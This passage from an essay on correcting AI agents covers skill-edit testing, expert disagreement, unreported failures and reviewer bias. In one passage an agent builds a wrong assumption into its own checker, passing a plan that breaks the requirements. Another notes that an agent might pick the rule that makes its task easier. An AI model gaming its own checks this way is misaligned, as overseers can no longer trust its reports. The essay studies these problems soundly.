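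Each condition ran only once, and a split of 8 to 12 could easily be chance, so this is not evidence that the skills were harmful overall. The results suggest that the skills helped more on hard tasks, where the average score for obeying the hard constraints rose from 0.24 to 0.35. On medium tasks, it fell from 0.66 to 0.59. The paper also reports a higher pass rate on hard tasks and lower pass rates on the rest, but those percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks and don't match the counts of 8 and 12.

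Individual runs show both effects. When the agent repaired a railway timetable without the skills, its plan broke the rules on stopping times for all 14 trains. It produced a good plan when it had the skills. When designing a cycling network without the skills, the agent ran its solver for 257 seconds and found the best answer. With a skill on network problems, it stopped the solver after about a minute, used a rougher method instead, and lost 18.6% of the benefit to residents. This fits the break-even calculation, since an agent that can already solve a task has more to lose from advice.

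### Testing a rule before adopting it

In *GRASP*, Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) test every change to an agent's skills on other tasks before adopting it. After each batch of tasks, a model groups the agent's failures by cause and proposes up to four edits. The agent then attempts up to 36 earlier tasks, once with its current skills and once with each proposed edit. It had failed half of these tasks and passed the other half.

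Let F₀ be the number of previously failed tasks that the agent solves with its current skills, and R₀ the number of previously passed tasks that it now fails. F and R are the same counts with the edit. The edit qualifies only if

(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0 and R ≤ R₀

Suppose F₀ is 3 and R₀ is 2. An edit with F = 8 and R = 2 qualifies, but one with F = 12 and R = 3 does not, even though its net gain is larger, because the agent fails one more task that it used to pass. This strict rule suits a bank that considers new failures worse than unsolved old ones.

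On a benchmark of tasks with electronic health records, the method raised the score of an open OpenAI model from 40.6% to 88.8%. When Moll and colleagues adopted the proposed edits without testing them, the score reached only 63.5%. Running the tests but ignoring their results gave 67.2% or 70.8%, depending on how they chose the edit, so most of the benefit of testing came from acting on the results. The experiment shows that testing rules helps, but it doesn't measure how often experts' rules would fail, because models wrote all the skills and an answer key scored them.

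A test on familiar tasks is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. When the researchers added the same test to five other methods for improving agents, all five improved by 1.6 to 15.0 points on familiar types of task, but the average change on new types was −0.1 points. GRASP did improve on new types in this benchmark. The researchers attribute this to its small library, where the model can rewrite and delete skills as well as add them. On a second benchmark, GRASP had no clear advantage on new types.

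A small test can also miss rare harm. If 1 in 50 of the bank's cases involves a reversed fee, a random sample of 18 previously passed cases will contain none about 70% of the time (0.98¹⁸ ≈ 0.70). The rule requiring a ticket for every payment would then pass. GRASP balances its sample by type of task, but this helps only if someone has already listed reversed fees as a separate type.

*ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar safeguard at BMO Financial Group, where agents audit the financial documents in mortgage applications. This comes closer to real expert correction, because reviewers flag a wrong decision and give the expected result. Several models then diagnose the errors separately, and by default the software drops any edit that too few of them propose. It also tests each new version on routine cases, answers without support in the documents, and special cases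 that the policy doesn't cover. The pass rate in each category must stay at or above 95% of its level at the start of the round.

The test by category matters because a gain in one kind of case can hide a loss in another. In a smaller run that learned from only 40 cases, 4 of the 9 candidate versions failed this test, even though each had looked better overall than a version already under consideration. In the main run, which learned from 210 cases, the final skills scored 80.0% on another 210 held-out cases, compared with 60.0% for skills that the bank's experts had edited directly and 23.3% for the same skills before those edits. The experts had relied on their own judgement and had not systematically retested the agent, so the gap may be due more to the lack of testing than to what they knew. The score counts a case as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, so it overstates performance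 for a bank that acts on the first answer.

ESCROW also keeps a pool of cases that earlier versions solved, and retests a sample of them at each update. Shu and colleagues replayed four successive rounds of the bank's feedback with and without this pool. The score on past cases stayed near 84% with the pool, but fell from 85.7% to 70.0% without it as new edits undid old repairs.

### When the test contains the same mistake

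These tests assume that the expected results are right. Suppose a reviewer overrides a correct audit decision. In ESCROW, a model can turn the override into a test case with the reviewer's answer as the expected result, and the software then looks for a rule that reproduces the mistake. If it finds one, the case joins the pool of solved cases, and later tests will count any edit that corrects the mistake as a regression. One wrong case among 210 won't usually decide the outcome, but a misunderstanding shared by a whole team could produce dozens.

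An agent that writes its own tests has the same problem. In one task from Li and colleagues, a factory must deliver a minimum share of every order. GPT-5.4 assumed that it could turn orders down, and it built that assumption into its checker. Its plan left out three orders but passed every check. The plan also made a profit of about 12,306, compared with 11,688 for a plan that met the requirement, so comparing profits would have favoured the wrong plan. In another task, the agent had the experts' skills but still recorded 516 passed checks on a plan that exceeded a production limit.

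The best protection is a test from a different source, such as the auditors' findings or the written policy. ESCROW links each skill to the policy clause behind it, which lets a reviewer compare the two. But experts are most useful when the rule isn't written down, and then the reviewer has no clause to check the skill against. A second expert can help, though colleagues who trained in the same office may have learned the same wrong practice.

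### Finding and removing a wrong rule

Some wrong rules will pass every test, so the bank also needs a way to notice them later. SAP's system records who contributed each memory and gives it a trust score from 0 to 10. The starting score depends on how recent the memory is and whether it includes examples and caveats, so a mistaken but well-presented correction will start high. Users and agents can then vote on it. The part of the score that reflects their votes is

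B = (vR + mC) / (v + m)

Here v is the number of votes, R is the share that are positive, C is the average expected before anyone votes, and m is the weight of that expectation. Suppose C is 0.7 and m is 10. Two negative votes lower B from 0.70 to 0.58, and ten lower it to 0.35. This prevents a couple of hostile votes from burying a good memory, but it also keeps a bad one in use for longer.

Dhanyamraju and Raghav acknowledge that a wrong memory that does not look suspicious may keep reaching agents until enough negative votes accumulate. If one use in 20 leads to a vote, ten votes take about 200 uses. With h = 0.4, as in the earlier calculation, the memory would cause about 80 extra failures in that time. The delay could be much longer for a mistake that nobody notices, such as an unnecessary ticket for a reversed fee.

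The system's developers have not yet shown that the trust score predicts whether a memory is useful, or that the store as a whole helps agents with their work. The system also scans new memories for security risks. In three repeats of a test with 56 artificial cases, this scan never accepted an unsafe memory. However, the developers wrote both the cases and the acceptable responses, and they point out that the result may partly reflect their own assumptions.

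Once someone finds a wrong rule, deleting it is easy, and a record of who wrote it helps the bank check other rules from the same person. But deleting the rule does not undo payments the agent has already made, or remove lessons that software later drew from runs in which the agent followed the rule. To find those lessons, the bank has to record which rules the agent used in each run and which runs each lesson came from. Otherwise the rule about tickets for reversed fees could return within weeks as a lesson drawn from the agent's own successful runs.

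## Whose judgement do the corrections carry?

Two experts can give an agent contradictory corrections without either being mistaken. This depends on whether they are correcting a fact, a local convention or a value judgement.

| What the expert corrects | In the refund case | How to settle a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | "The disputed charge was $84, not $48." | Look at the records |
| A local convention | "Open a ticket before the refund." | Ask the institution whose convention it is |
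| A value judgement | "Refund small sums before the shop replies, because customers shouldn't have to wait." | Someone with the authority to do so has to choose |

The wording of a correction often doesn't show whether it states a policy or one person's judgement. "Never refund before the shop replies" could be the bank's policy or one supervisor's caution. The record of a corrected run similarly doesn't show which steps were required and which were choices.

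### Three psychiatrists and one reply

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 replies by language models to invented messages about mental health. Among other things, they rated whether each reply made the limits of an AI clear. Expert C gave a high mark only if the reply told the user outright that it came from an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the 170 replies that Expert A gave 4 out of 5, Expert C gave 163 a 2. Expert B cared most about whether people would go on to seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply would make them close the chat.

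Suppose an agent ends its reply to a user who feels hopeless with a vague line about the limits of online advice. Expert C would probably tell it to say plainly that it is an AI. Expert B might tell it to cut the line, and Expert A might change nothing. These corrections are a guess based on interviews with the three psychiatrists, who only rated replies, but all three would be defensible in psychiatric practice. An agent trained on one psychiatrist's corrections would learn that psychiatrist's view of what an AI should be.

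### How often do professionals agree?

How much people agree depends heavily on what they judge and how researchers count agreement. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI had professionals from 44 occupations compare unlabelled finished work by models and by people in their own field. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether an AI's answer to a health question met a given criterion. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had three Thai bar examiners mark the same 15 exam answers, drawn from a pool written by law students and language models. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from AI.

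| Who judged | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals in Patwardhan and colleagues | Average agreement between two graders, where a tie against a preference counts as half | 70.8% |
| Physicians in Borgohain and Mariathas | Share of 29,511 cases in which every grader gave the same yes or no | 77.5% |
| Psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues | Intraclass correlation for a single rater (1 is perfect) | 0.09 to 0.30, depending on the aspect |
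| Examiners in Akarajaradwong and colleagues | Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.36 |
| Experts in *What Users Cannot See* | Weighted kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.80 for soothing, 0.69 for reframing, 0.40 for endorsing |

Both percentages overstate how far the experts share a judgement, because they include agreement by chance. The physicians answered "yes" 77% of the time. Two people answering at random at that rate would agree in 0.77² + 0.23², or about 65%, of cases. The physicians' 77.5% is therefore a little over a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. For GDPval, two graders who each tossed a coin would agree half the time. Agreement on GDPval was highest for the work of weaker models, which graders could more easily tell from a professional's, so it may well be lower for today's models.

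The psychiatrists' low intraclass correlations probably overstate their disagreement. An intraclass correlation compares the disagreement between raters with the differences between the things they rate, so it falls when most replies are of similar quality. The psychiatrists' ratings typically lay only about half a point from their average on a five-point scale. But the differences were systematic, with Expert A rating replies higher than Expert C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%. The psychiatrists also disagreed more about replies to suicidal users, where a bad reply could do the most harm, than about replies concerning ADHD.

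Nearly all of the bar examiners' disagreement came from three answers to one question. The candidates had reached the right conclusion without citing the deciding section of the law, and the official grading rules didn't cover such answers. One examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Without these three answers, alpha rose to 0.73. Three answers are a small sample to generalize from, but they show how competent examiners can disagree about whether an answer passes when the rules have a gap.

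Experts also disagree more often when they lack information. In the HealthBench data, physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out relevant context. They split on 13.2% of cases where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where medicine has no clear answer. A bank could avoid some contradictory corrections by showing each supervisor the customer's full file, though missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

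### Who gets recruited

The professionals who wrote GDPval's tasks had an average of 14 years' experience, and OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Applicants needed a record of recognition, promotion and management responsibility, and had to pass an interview and a quiz. This is a sensible way to find skilled people, but it also favours those who have done well in large organisations. The former employers that Patwardhan and colleagues list include Goldman Sachs, Boeing and several large law firms. If a credit union with six employees trained its agent on corrections from these professionals, the agent might learn to require approvals from departments that the credit union doesn't have.

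Recording where each expert has worked, and for what kind of client, would let developers see whose conventions are missing. This would help more than choosing experts with more years of experience, which won't solve the problem and may make it worse if experienced people are more attached to their former employers' conventions.

### Failures that nobody corrects

Developers can learn only from the failures that someone notices and explains. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what people do when an exchange goes wrong, using 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai from April and May 2026. The sample covers ordinary chats but excludes Anthropic's agent products. A language model labelled each conversation, and the researchers saw only the grouped results. They had tuned the instructions for each label on just ten conversations from another dataset,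 so readers should treat the exact percentages with some caution.

Misunderstandings, vague requests, model errors or other problems slowed or blocked the user in 49.7% of conversations. In 78.7% of these, the user tried to fix the problem. About half of the users supplied missing material or corrected the output directly, and 22.3% rephrased the request. Conversations ended productively 81.5% of the time when users challenged the model's reasoning and 76.8% of the time when they corrected a factual error. People who can do either probably know more about the subject, so their knowledge may partly explain these results.

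This suggests that users correct the output often, but less often where corrections matter most. Users substantially reworked the output in 60% of conversations about consequential tasks and 52% of those with the highest stakes. Users also criticised the output less at the highest stakes, while the share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. Some of these users may have been checking the answer carefully, but their questions don't show the agent what it should have done.

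Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, looked for failures that users never mentioned. They had Claude Opus 4.6 review 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It labelled about 63,000 as containing a failure, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Often the user accepted a confident wrong answer, received a plausible response that missed the purpose, or left.

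The 79% is partly due to how people used the service. In most conversations the user sent only one message, so they had no chance to object in the chat. In longer conversations, 50% of failures had no overt sign. The researchers also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old messages. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still invisible. But no user saw these new answers, so the result is only weak evidence about whether people now notice more.

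Even 50% is a serious gap, and it varies by type of work. Overt complaints were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and see that it doesn't work. Corrections collected from ordinary use will therefore include too many failures that are easy to check, and too many from people who persist. At the bank, a customer whose valid claim the agent refused may give up without complaining, and a supervisor who reviews only complaints will never see the case.

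Other corrections never reach the developers. An accountant may repair an agent's spreadsheet after the chat has ended and send it straight to a client. Or the user may say only that the work is wrong. *I Scold My AI. I Would Fail A Student For That* (Illingworth, 2026) is a professor's account of his own 366 sessions with a coding agent. He reports that when something went wrong, he said so and left the agent to fix it 71.8% of the time, and named a specific error 3.8% of the time. This is one person's habit, but probably a common one.

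The bank could compare the agent's draft with the version a clerk finally sent, and ask experts to review a random sample of runs, including those that seemed to succeed. Random review takes more expert time per failure found, since most runs will be fine, but it is the only one of these sources that doesn't depend on somebody having complained or made a change.

### When the reviewer knows that an AI did the work

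An expert who reviews a failure may still correct only part of it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (*PNAS Nexus*), an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the proposed one too harsh. Others saw only one, so the fair mark was 2 and the proposed one too lenient. The researchers told teachers, at random, that the proposed mark came from either a colleague or an AI. The teachers then gave their own mark.

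When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they believed it came from an AI. Their marks were on average about 1.4 points from the fair mark when the proposal was labelled as a colleague's and 1.6 points when it was labelled as an AI's. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the gap at 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

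The label had a modest effect compared with the errors that remained under either label. The proposed mark was three points too low and the list made the right mark easy to work out, but teachers who thought the proposal came from a colleague still left nearly half of the error in place. Real reviews are harder, though teachers may take more care when their own pupil is affected than when answering a survey.

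The effect was clear among teachers who were younger, had higher degrees or were confident with technology, and small or absent among the others, although some of these differences were uncertain. A company might naturally choose people with those traits to review an agent. The paper attributes much of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as more competent. That explanation is weak, because the teachers answered questions about competence after giving their marks, and on average they rated the AI's ability below a colleague's.

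Experts don't always defer to AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight. The direction of the bias may depend on the profession and the task, but any consistent bias will affect the corrections. If the bank's supervisors behaved like the teachers, they would correct a wrongly refused refund less fully when they knew an AI had refused it than when they thought a colleague had. For wrongly paid refunds, their belief about who had made the decision would make no clear difference. Hiding who made the decision would remove the effect of the AI label, but reviewers would still tend to stay close to the proposed answer unless they wrote down their own first.

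### Eight experts out of ten

Even experts who notice every failure may know only one kind of customer. Suppose ten supervisors correct the bank's agent. Eight come from city branches where clerks confirm every refund through the bank's app, and the other two confirm refunds by letter. Only 60% of the bank's customers use the app, so the other 40% would never see a confirmation sent there.

If the bank adopts the majority's rule, the agent will be wrong for 40% of customers. Asking more supervisors from the same branches won't help. With 1,000 of them, the vote would be about 800 to 200, which looks far more convincing, but the rule would still be wrong for the same 40%. The vote measures how common a convention is among the experts the bank asked, not how many customers it suits.

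If every customer must get the same treatment, the majority rule is still better than sending everyone letters, which would suit only 40%. It is also better than following a randomly chosen supervisor each time, which would be right for 56% of customers (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). But if a missed message does more than 1.5 times as much harm as an unwanted letter, sending everyone letters would do less harm overall, because the two policies do equal harm at exactly 1.5 times (0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6).

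The bank can do better than either rule if it can tell the customers apart. If it correctly identifies a customer's group with probability q and chooses accordingly, it will be right for a share q of customers, so sorting beats the majority rule when q exceeds 60%. The bank can check the account to see whether a customer uses the app. It is much harder to tell from a few sentences whether a distressed person would be helped or put off by a reminder that they are talking to an AI.

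### Four ways to handle disagreement

Pooling several experts' corrections works well against random mistakes. If three supervisors each have an independent 80% chance of reading a figure correctly, their majority will be right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). Averaging the psychiatrists' ratings also raised their overall reliability from 0.27 to 0.53. But when Expert A gives a reply a 4 and Expert C gives it a 2, the average of 3 matches neither expert's standard. Corrections are even harder to average than ratings, because an agent must either include a reminder or leave it out.

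Replacing some of the experts with models could make pooling worse. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 26 language models mark the same exam answers as the three examiners. On the disputed answers, 22 of the models gave marks close to those of the two lenient examiners, and none consistently matched the strict one. If a developer added these models to the panel, the strict examiner's legitimate reading of the rules would go from a third of the votes to almost none.

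A senior expert could decide the disputed cases instead. This produces a clear answer and someone accountable for it, and the adjudicator can ask both sides for their reasons, which voting doesn't allow. But if two colleagues disagree about values, the decision only adds the authority of rank to one view. The same exam answer could get a 1 or a 7 depending on which examiner the Bar Council promoted. Adjudicators also see only the disagreements that reach them, so they can't correct a convention that the whole panel shares.

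Developers can also preserve the disagreement by storing both corrections with the experts' reasons. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that a benchmark with the full spread of labels can distinguish a model that was wrong from one that agreed with a minority of physicians. Jafari and colleagues recommend training methods that learn from the disagreement instead of averaging it out. However, a split between two reviewers is weak evidence of two schools of thought, and 94% of the HealthBench cases had only two reviewers. The split may not even reflect stable opinions. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined the same biopsies repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time.

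The agent also has to act eventually. It can explain both views to a customer who asks for advice, or pass the case to a person, but it must either send the $84 now or wait for the shop's reply. If its memory store holds two contradictory rules, it might pick whichever one makes the task easier.

The remaining option is to apply a correction only when the agent is working for the person or institution that gave it. TellOnce does this with users' preferences, and it suits preferences such as an analyst's liking for short summaries. It would be a poor way to handle facts, because a correct account balance is correct for everyone. It also gives the agent fewer examples to learn from. If ten supervisors each correct eight runs, an agent that keeps their lessons separate has eight examples for each supervisor instead of 80. A supervisor's preference about refunds also affects customers, and two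 customers with the same complaint shouldn't get different answers because different supervisors were on duty.

### The case for a house rule

A bank may reasonably want one rule, even if competent people disagree with it, so that customers can expect equal treatment, auditors know what to look for, and clerks can predict what the agent will do. A company that offers mental health support could likewise require every reply to say that it comes from an AI. An expert who thinks this unnecessary could still check whether a reply complied.

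Clear criteria seem to help experts agree. All three bar examiners marked similarly where the grading rules were specific. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers agreed closely when they had a detailed list of the issues an answer should cover. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) reports that agreement between legal reviewers on correctness improved by 11% when they judged an answer point by point instead of giving it an overall score. Some disagreements that look like clashes of professional values may therefore come from vague instructions.

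But agreement about whether an agent followed a rule is no evidence that the rule is good. If the bank tells its agent to confirm every refund through the app, supervisors will agree about whether it did so, even though 40% of customers will miss the message. Someone responsible for the rule's effects on all customers should therefore choose it, rather than whichever supervisor happened to correct the first failed run. The bank should also record the rule as its own decision, with the name of the person responsible and the experts' objections, so that a clerk helping a customer without the app knows whom to ask for an exception.

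## Can experts still correct long runs by highly capable agents?

A supervisor can read all twelve steps of the refund case in a few minutes. But the failed runs in *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which came from coding, travel-planning, web and service tasks, averaged 156 steps. The median run continued for 48 steps after the mistake that caused the failure. To correct such a run, an expert has to work out what the agent knew at each point, which later steps merely carried the mistake forward, and which other mistakes the agent had already fixed.

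### What it costs to read a run

Experts working for In and colleagues needed about 14 minutes for runs averaging 8 steps and 31 minutes for runs averaging 33. If the time keeps rising at that rate, about 0.7 minutes per extra step, a run of 156 steps would take nearly two hours. This estimate is rough because it relies on only two data points and datasets count steps differently. However, *TRAIL* (2025) reports a similar total of 110 to 120 minutes per run, including 30 to 40 minutes of annotation and four rounds of checking.

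*MAADBench* (2026) estimates that those labels cost about $38 per run, and about $9 for the Who&When dataset, where each failure took close to half an hour to label. Both estimates assume a wage of $20 an hour. If an accountant who charges $150 an hour did the same work, it would cost about $285 and $69.

Long runs are also harder to label consistently. Zhang, Feng and colleagues employed 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science. When two of them labelled the same run, they chose exactly the same step 40.3% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. Having a second person label each run doubles the labelling cost and often leaves a disagreement that somebody else has to resolve.

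Experts can save time by reading backwards. The annotators for *CodeTracer* (2026) start from the failing test, find the step that produced the error, and ask which earlier decision led to that step, repeating this until they find no earlier mistake. In the refund case, a supervisor would start from the ticket that the agent couldn't close, see that no ticket existed, and arrive at step 5 without stopping at the misspelt surname. Each annotator also receives all the runs on the same task, so they learn the task only once. Diagrams like VibeTrace's also speed up the reading. But reading backwards requires a visible symptom. If the agent had never tried to close a ticket, the supervisor would have seen only a successful refund.

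### Where to spend an expert's attention

In the runs that Duan and colleagues studied, agents repaired about half of their errors without help (54.8% on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks). They usually did so within a few steps, though the slowest recovery took 78. If an expert stepped in at every error, about half of the interventions would therefore be unnecessary. Waiting a few steps would avoid many of these, but the delay is acceptable only for minor errors such as a misspelt surname, not for errors such as a mistaken payment.

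One unrepaired error seems to be enough to make a task fail. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from only some, and 20.6% when they recovered from none. So the expert needs to find the errors that the agent won't fix.

Duan and colleagues built ReCoF to predict whether an agent will repair its own error. At the moment of an error, it receives the task and up to five recent steps, and combines a language model's assessment with classifiers trained on earlier errors and their outcomes. On desktop tasks, it flagged between 59% and 75% of the errors that the agent never repaired, depending on the agent. About 70% of its warnings were correct, so roughly three in ten calls to the expert would be unnecessary. ReCoF also works only once an error has been identified, which is itself difficult. Nobody intervened in these runs, so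 the study can't show whether help would have rescued them.

Roboticists worked on the same problem earlier. In ThriftyDAgger (Hoque et al., 2021), a robot asks a human for help when its situation is novel or risky. It measures novelty by how much several versions of its policy differ on the next action, and risk by a learned estimate of its chance of success. Developers choose how often the robot may ask, and the method sets its novelty and risk thresholds to match. A disputed $84 charge would not be novel to the bank's agent, but the situation might count as risky after an early refund if the estimate had been trained on enough cases that failed this way.

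A high risk of failure doesn't mean that help would change the result, however. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured the effect of help directly. They took 1,864 runs by two open models, from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, on app, household and shopping tasks. At every step except the last, they inserted guidance and let the agent continue to the end. The guidance came from the agent's own reflection, a critic, a stronger model that chose the next action, or an advisor with notes on past failures. All four were models, so none of the roughly 82,000 continuations contains a human correction. The value of helping in run τ at step t is

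Δ(τ, t) = S(τ′) − S(τ)

where S is the final score and τ′ is the run with the guidance. In a run that would have succeeded anyway, Δ can only be zero or negative. On the app tasks, guidance at a random step of a successful run lowered the average score by up to 14 points for Gemma and 32 for Qwen. Some of this is luck, because a successful run may fail when it is repeated from the middle, with or without guidance.

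Guidance often helped most at a step other than the one with the error. In failed runs that guidance could rescue, the first error (as judged afterwards) was typically in the last third, while the most useful steps for guidance were in the middle. Guidance even helped less at steps judged wrong than at steps judged right. This fits the refund example, where a reminder about tickets is more useful at step 4 than after the money has gone. But it means that supervisors can't use labels for the decisive error, which take so much work to produce, to decide when to speak up in the next run.

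Li and colleagues then trained a monitor, VoS, to predict Δ from 14 measures of the agent's uncertainty. It intervenes only where the predicted gain passes a threshold, set so that VoS would intervene in at most a chosen share of the successful training runs, between 5% and 30%. VoS raised scores in all 12 settings, by 7.8 points on average. The gains ranged from 1 point for Qwen on app tasks to 26 for Qwen on household tasks. But guiding every run once lowered Qwen's score on the app tasks by 9.9 points.

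A company can't ask its experts for 82,000 corrections to train such a monitor. If it uses guidance from models instead, the monitor could call the human at the wrong moment, because the four kinds of guidance barely agreed on which step of a run was best (correlations of 0.02 to 0.19).

### When the agent is right more often than the expert

Suppose a reviewer flags 60% of an agent's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, and 80% of the reviewer's replacements are right. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers from each of two agents.

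| | Agent with 90% accuracy | Agent with 98% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 900 | 980 |
| Wrong answers that the reviewer repairs | 100 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 | 20 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 10 |
| Right answers that the reviewer spoils | 900 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 18 | 980 × 0.1 × 0.2 ≈ 20 |
| Right after review | 930 | 970 |

A reviewer who corrects 48% of an agent's wrong answers and spoils 2% of its right ones raises one agent's accuracy from 90% to 93% but lowers another's from 98% to 97%. The more accurate agent has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil. If a is the agent's accuracy, review leaves it unchanged when 0.48(1 − a) = 0.02a, which gives a = 96%.

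The true break-even point may be lower, because the answers that a very good agent gets wrong are probably hard for the reviewer too. If only 40% of the reviewer's replacements for wrong answers are right, the break-even point falls to about 92%.

If a verifier has already identified the failed answers, the reviewer sees only the better agent's 20 failures and can't replace a right answer with a wrong one. Even if only half of the replacements are right, accuracy rises to 99%. This is a strong argument for collecting corrections on runs that are known to have failed. Reviewers can still raise false alarms about individual steps, however. Most steps in a failed 156-step run are fine, and a reviewer who objects to 10% of the good ones will wrongly criticise about 15.

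Studies of real overrides suggest that the second column of the table is plausible. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. They seem to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to have reacted less to striking events.

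In medicine, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was right 97.7% of the time. Pathologists did better with its help than without it, but their final diagnosis was still wrong in 8.3% of readings, so the AI alone would have made fewer errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews randomised trials of language models in diagnosis and patient care, including one from 2026, and finds that doctors with AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone.

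Hospital records are harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed the introduction of an AI that looks for blood clots in lung scans. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it reported in the first year and 12% in the second, either because they had learned when to trust it or because they had stopped checking. When a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not reported, neither radiologist nor AI found a clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. This is limited evidence that the radiologists were wrong, because only 3.8% of all patients came back for a second scan, and treatment may have dissolved some of the clots by then.

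Overrides can also serve a purpose that the algorithm does not account for. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a study of child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose judgement narrowed the gap in investigation referral rates between Black and white children from 20% to 9%. It also cites an experiment in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

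All of these systems made predictions or diagnoses, and none was an agent carrying out a multi-step task. The evidence is still enough to reject the assumption that an expert's override is a correction by default.

### Checking a proof without being able to repair it

Recent mathematics shows that telling whether work is right, understanding it, and supplying what is missing are separate abilities, though they usually go together in an expert. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, posed in 2009, concerns the limits of quantum computers. A proof proposed in 2019 turned out to contain a fallacy, as Aaronson (2026) recalls in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. Experts could see that the proof failed, but no one could supply a correct one until an AI did in November 2026.

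Software checks the largest recent proofs. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for over 160 years the most famous open problem about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Within a day, several independent checkers had confirmed that it is correct, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But mathematicians do not yet understand the proof. Landymore (2026) writes in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it is about 60,000 pages long and came with no explanation in ordinary language. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know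 why the theorem is true".

Specialists in the exact subject have had the same trouble. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the solutions to hard problems. Aaronson (2026) wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had so far understood almost none of the proofs. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years towards a proof of the conjecture, told Aaronson that the paper was impossible to read without AI help. She had a model assemble the main claims about one component from statements scattered through the text.

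These proofs succeeded, so they needed no correction. If the Riemann proof had broken down at line 9 million, Lean would have rejected it and reported where the check failed. Supplying the missing step would have required an understanding of the surrounding argument, and at present that probably means another run of the model. An expert in this case has little to add to the training signal for individual steps.

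### What experts can still do

One proposal is to have a model help the expert find the error. Failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) average 65,100 tokens, the equivalent of about 49,000 words of ordinary prose, or over three hours of reading. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore suggests a few places where the error may be, and a person accepts, moves or rejects each one. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) gives its annotators draft labels from three models.

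Help from an AI can improve expert judgement on balance. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions and then saw an AI's answer with its sources. They corrected 110 of their wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, raising their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

But a draft also influences the person who checks it, as the proposed marks did with the Greek teachers, so when two reviewers start from the same draft, their agreement is poor evidence that it was right. In *Failure as a Process* (2026), two annotators who worked from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6 agreed closely on failed coding runs (kappa between 0.78 and 0.94). The students who labelled LongRCA Bench saw only factual summaries, with no suggested cause, and agreed on the exact step in two pairs out of five. The tasks and measures differ, so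 the gap doesn't show how much the draft contributed.

The model can't take over this work either. With a DeepSeek Flash model, the best of six automatic methods on LongRCA Bench found the exact step in 24.1% of runs. This is less poor than it sounds, because the students often disagreed with each other, and a stronger model might do better.

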